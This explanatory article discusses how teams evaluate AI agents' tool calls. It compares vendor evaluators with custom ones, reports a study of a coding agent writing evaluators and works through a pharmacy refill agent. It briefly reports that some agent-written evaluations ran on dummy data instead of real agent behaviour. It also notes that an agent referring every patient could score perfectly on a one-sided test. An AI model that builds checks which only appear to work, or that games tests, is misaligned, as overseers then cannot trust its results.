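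Vendors' pre-built evaluators are the quickest way to start. AWS advertises that its built-in evaluators need no configuration, while Arize "highly" recommends editing its templates for each use case. Arize also describes general metrics as a coarse signal that can miss the failures that matter most, even though it makes general evaluators itself. For example, a scheduling agent can give a relevant response but choose the wrong time zone, and a support agent can answer a question but leave out a required disclosure.

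In *AI Evals* on hamel.dev, Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar advise teams against using ready-made metrics to measure quality, arguing that they "waste time and create false confidence", although they can help a team find traces to inspect. Husain and Shankar want a domain expert to read about 100 varied traces, at least the first 30 without suggestions from a model, and note whatever went wrong. The team then groups the notes into kinds of fault, fixes the easy faults, and builds evaluators for the important ones that persist.

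Husain and Shankar object mainly to scores for vague qualities such as helpfulness and coherence. Tool selection and argument validity are more definite, and they recommend checking both. Their objection therefore applies less strongly to tool-call templates, but it still applies when the right tool depends on an unwritten policy.

Building a judge model for each fault also takes a lot of labelling. Husain and Shankar recommend 100 to 200 labelled examples per judge, if possible with 30 to 50 failures in the tuning set and as many in the final test. If a fault occurs in 1% of traces, a team would need to check about 6,000 random traces to find even 60 failures, so it would have to search for likely cases or plant faults instead. Husain and Shankar base their argument mostly on teaching and consulting experience, and they teach a paid course on this method.

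Anthropic recommends writing evaluations for planned features before an agent can perform them, and OpenAI's *Evaluation best practices* also favours testing from the start. Husain and Shankar generally advise against writing evaluators first, because nobody can foresee all the ways a language model will fail. The two positions overlap in practice, since Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 tasks drawn from real failures, and Husain and Shankar make an exception for constraints that a team knows in advance. For example, a pharmacy knows before launch that its agent must not exceed a prescribed dose, but it may learn only from traces that the agent treats "as needed" as "every day".

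OpenAI's guide also warns against "overly generic metrics", citing perplexity and BLEU, two numerical scores for text, so the warning isn't aimed at tool-call evaluators. *How evals drive the next chapter in AI for businesses* (OpenAI, 2025) advises managers to build tests for each workflow, review 50 to 100 early outputs, and have a domain expert regularly audit any model that grades.

### What a coding agent builds

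Custom evaluators would be more attractive if a coding agent could write them. In *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation*, Zhou, Woo and colleagues (2026) tested this at AWS by having Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, write evaluations for 20 agents in 14 domains, including hotel search and medical documents. Each agent had one general and one specific set of requirements, which made 40 attempts per method. An attempt succeeded if the code ran the first time and gave meaningful results, rather than, for example, a score of zero for every trace.

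The researchers also built EvalAgent, which gives the coding agent reusable code, current software documentation and instructions for designing evaluations. The table shows results with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the underlying model.

| What the coding agent had | Evaluations that worked the first time |
|---|---|
| The agent's source code | 60% |
| Source code and traces | 35% |
| Source code, traces and a planning stage | 30% |
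| All of these plus EvalAgent's materials | 65% |
| EvalAgent without the current documentation | 20% |

The 60% is probably too high. Zhou and colleagues note that some of these evaluations ran on dummy test data instead of the agent's real behaviour, which should count as a failure by their own definition. In the last row, EvalAgent without current documentation produced working code less often than a coding agent with none of EvalAgent's materials, so its advice on evaluation was not enough to produce code that ran.

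That advice improved what the evaluations measured. With a planning stage but no guidance, the coding agent wrote an average of 12 metrics and about 1,900 lines of code for each agent it evaluated, and its evaluations counted keywords for 15 of the 20 agents. One scored travel itineraries by searching for 30 action verbs, so "the museum was closed" got the same score as a detailed plan for a visit. EvalAgent wrote an average of 289 lines and used keywords for four agents. When the researchers asked for a single metric, however, the methods without guidance succeeded 50–55% of the time and EvalAgent 60%. With five metrics, the methods without guidance fell to 30–40%, so a team that lacks such guidance should probably request one check at a time.

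Three experts compared EvalAgent's evaluations with those from the planning method, without knowing which was which. Claude Opus 4.5 made the same comparisons and chose the experts' overall winner in 39 of 40 cases. But EvalAgent won so often that always choosing it would have matched the experts in about 36 cases, judging from the published results. Opus also matched the experts on 75% of 200 judgments about specific points, such as code quality and the relevance of the metrics. Always choosing EvalAgent would have done slightly better, because the experts preferred it in 79.5% of these judgments.

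More importantly, the experts judged the plans, metrics and code, but the study did not test whether the generated evaluators' verdicts on traces were right. An evaluator that passed every dangerous refill could still run without errors, give varied scores and win the comparison.

A team that builds an evaluator automatically therefore still needs domain labels. Automation saves time on writing the evaluation, which takes less work than labelling. EvalAgent took about four minutes to write an evaluation, while labelling 100 traces at the rate of the benchmark audit by Vaghasiya and colleagues would take 18 hours.

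A trial by Husain (2026), described in *Claude’s new auto eval tool*, supports the same conclusion. Husain and a colleague used Anthropic's new evaluation builder on conversations from an apartment-leasing assistant. The tool recommended an evaluator for call transfers before they had reviewed any conversations, then combined four checks into one pass/fail result, although three needed only code. But it also found problems that other automatic tools had missed, including some with handoffs to humans. This was one trial of software that its developer has promised to change, but it suggests that such tools can already propose possible faults for a domain expert to consider.

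### A pharmacy refill agent

Suppose an online pharmacy's agent handles repeat prescriptions with three tools: `get_prescription`, `create_refill` and `refer_to_pharmacist`. A patient asks for more blood-pressure tablets and mentions starting another medicine last week. The prescription allows 30 tablets of 5 mg, with two refills left. The agent orders that quantity and strength and tells the patient the tablets will be ready tomorrow, which matches the tool's result.

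A general tool-selection evaluator will probably pass this run, because the patient asked for a refill. The arguments match the prescription, and the trace supports the collection date. But the pharmacy's policy requires a pharmacist to check any new medicine for interactions before a refill, and this rule is in neither the schemas nor the evaluators' prompts. Three pre-built evaluators could each be right on their own criteria and still pass a run that might harm the patient. Husain and Shankar recommend testing preconditions separately, because a valid tool call is still wrong if the agent skipped a required check.

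| What to check | Grader | Can a pre-built evaluator do it? | What the pharmacy adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required fields and data types | Code | Yes, unchanged | Nothing |
| Quantity, strength and date of refill | Code | No | Limits that a pharmacist has approved |
| Exactly one matching order in the system | Code | No | A query to the order database |
| Support for every statement to the patient | Judge model | Perhaps unchanged, after a local test | A stricter pass threshold, if needed |
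| Choice between refill and referral | Judge model and code | Only after editing | The rules for referral |
| Wording, such as no personal medical advice | Judge model | No | Examples of allowed and forbidden wording |
| Possible interactions, side effects or pregnancy | Pharmacist | No | Clinical judgment |

The pharmacy can make the referral check easier by splitting it between a judge model and code. The judge decides only whether the patient mentioned a new medicine, a side effect or a pregnancy, so it doesn't have to work out the pharmacy's policy. If the patient did, code checks that `refer_to_pharmacist` came before `create_refill` and that no order went through without approval. Anthropic also suggests letting a judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks information, and the pharmacy could send those conversations to a pharmacist.

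The order query works on live traffic because the prescription gives the expected strength and quantity. As in Tool-Veritas, the judge should not be able to override a failed code check.

Some of these checks should also run before the agent acts, because detecting an excessive dose the next morning is too late to prevent it. hamel.dev distinguishes evaluators, which usually grade a run afterwards, from guardrails, which can stop an output or action immediately. Guardrails must be fast and must rarely block sound requests, so a dose limit written in code is much better suited to the role than a judge model.

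### Keeping the evaluator accurate

An evaluator that passes its first test can become unreliable when the judge model, the agent or the pharmacy's policy changes, so the team needs to record exactly which version it tested. OpenAI's *Build an Agent Improvement Loop with Traces, Evals, and Codex* (2026), a worked example about a financial analyst agent, sets the agent model, the judge model and the version of the testing software in one block of code. Husain and Shankar prefer to keep prompts in Git, a version-control system, alongside the application's code.

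With that record, the team can rerun a fixed set of labelled traces after each change. Somebody should read every verdict that changed, because the overall result can stay the same while the errors change. For example, the pharmacy's evaluator might get 188 of 200 traces right both before and after an update, but now catch six wrong collection dates that it used to miss and miss six skipped referrals that it used to catch. It also helps to run the old version twice to see how many verdicts change by chance.

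The old labels can go out of date too, depending on what changed.

| What changed | Are the old labels still correct? | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The judge model, its prompt or the pass threshold | Yes | Rerun the fixed set |
| The agent's model or instructions | Yes, but they may not cover its new mistakes | Label traces from the new version |
| A tool or its schema | Perhaps not where the agent uses that tool | Correct or replace those traces, then rerun |
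| A policy | Not in the cases it affects | Relabel those cases, then rerun |

For example, the pharmacy might shorten the period for early refills from seven days to five. A refill six days early, which was sound under the old rule, would then be faulty. An evaluator that still applied the old rule would agree perfectly with the old labels.

Deliberately damaged traces are useful additional tests of an evaluator, as in Mohammadi's simulated support desk. The pharmacy could change 30 tablets to 90 in a sound trace, remove the referral, or duplicate the order. The team should report these results separately from results on real faults, which may be harder to detect.

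The tests also need cases where the agent shouldn't take the action being tested. If the pharmacy tests only with patients who need a referral, an agent that refers everyone will get a perfect score. When Anthropic tested web search in its Claude chatbot, it found that it needed both questions that called for a search and questions that didn't.

Old traces and planted faults will not reveal a kind of mistake that nobody has thought of. Husain and Shankar suggest reading at least 100 fresh traces every two to four weeks and 10 to 20 a week in between, with a new analysis after any incident. They also recommend running an evaluation less often, or retiring it, once every example passes. Anthropic instead keeps running regression tests, which check that an agent can still do what it used to, and expects them to pass nearly every time. Husain and Shankar agree with Anthropic about serious faults.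 Before every release, they would run a judge that checks for leaks of confidential information, even if it is expensive and every example currently passes.

A vendor may also withdraw the product. OpenAI scheduled its Evals platform to become read-only on October 31, 2026 and to shut down on November 30. OpenAI (2026) recommends Promptfoo, an open-source alternative, and tells users to validate any grader they recreate there before using it to check whether an agent has got worse. A team needs its labelled traces and prompts to recreate and validate a grader, so it should keep its own copies.

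### What would a wrong grade cost?

How much testing an evaluator needs depends on what happens when it is wrong.

| Use | Cost of a missed fault | Cost of a false alarm | Is a pre-built evaluator enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding traces to read | The fault stays unread | A few minutes of reading | Yes, alongside a random sample |
| Comparing two versions of an agent | The worse version may win | The better version may lose | Only with labels from both versions |
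| Blocking a release | A faulty agent reaches patients | A delay | Only for faults it reliably catches in a local test |
| Certifying safety | Serious harm | A safe agent stays out of use | No |

If a team uses the evaluator only to choose which traces to read, reading a random sample as well can reveal faults that the evaluator misses. Using it to compare versions of an agent is riskier because it may make more errors on one version than on the other, as Fiedler's judges did with two models' exam answers.

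Blocking releases calls for very few false alarms. Suppose the pharmacy tests each new version on 100 cases, the agent handles all of them correctly, and a judge model has a false-alarm rate of only 2%. If its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ = 0.87, or 87%.

Requiring every case to pass would therefore block most good releases. Husain and Shankar favour code over judge models for release tests, and suggest reporting faults that should block a release separately from those the team can tolerate. A team can still use a judge model if a person reads each flag before it blocks a release.

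Certification is harder because serious faults may be very rare. Suppose the pharmacy wants evidence that fewer than one refill in 10,000 has a serious fault. An evaluator grades *n* random traces, pharmacists check every flag, and they confirm no serious faults. With fault rate *p* and recall *r*, the probability of this clean result is (1 − *pr*)ⁿ, which is about 5% when *npr* = 3. The 95% upper limit on the fault rate is therefore about

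3 / (*nr*).

The pharmacy would need 30,000 traces with perfect recall and 37,500 with 80% recall. If the false-alarm rate were 5%, the pharmacists would check about 1,900 flags from those 37,500 traces. This is far less work than reading 30,000 traces, so the evaluator could help a lot.

But the calculation requires the evaluator's recall for serious faults, which is hard to measure because there are almost no real examples of faults this rare. If the true recall is 20%, the same clean result shows only that the fault rate is below about one in 2,500. Planted faults give a useful estimate if they are as hard to detect as real ones, but they can't include kinds of fault that nobody has thought of. For its most dangerous orders, the pharmacy would still need dose limits in its software and a pharmacist's approval, however good the evaluator's record is.
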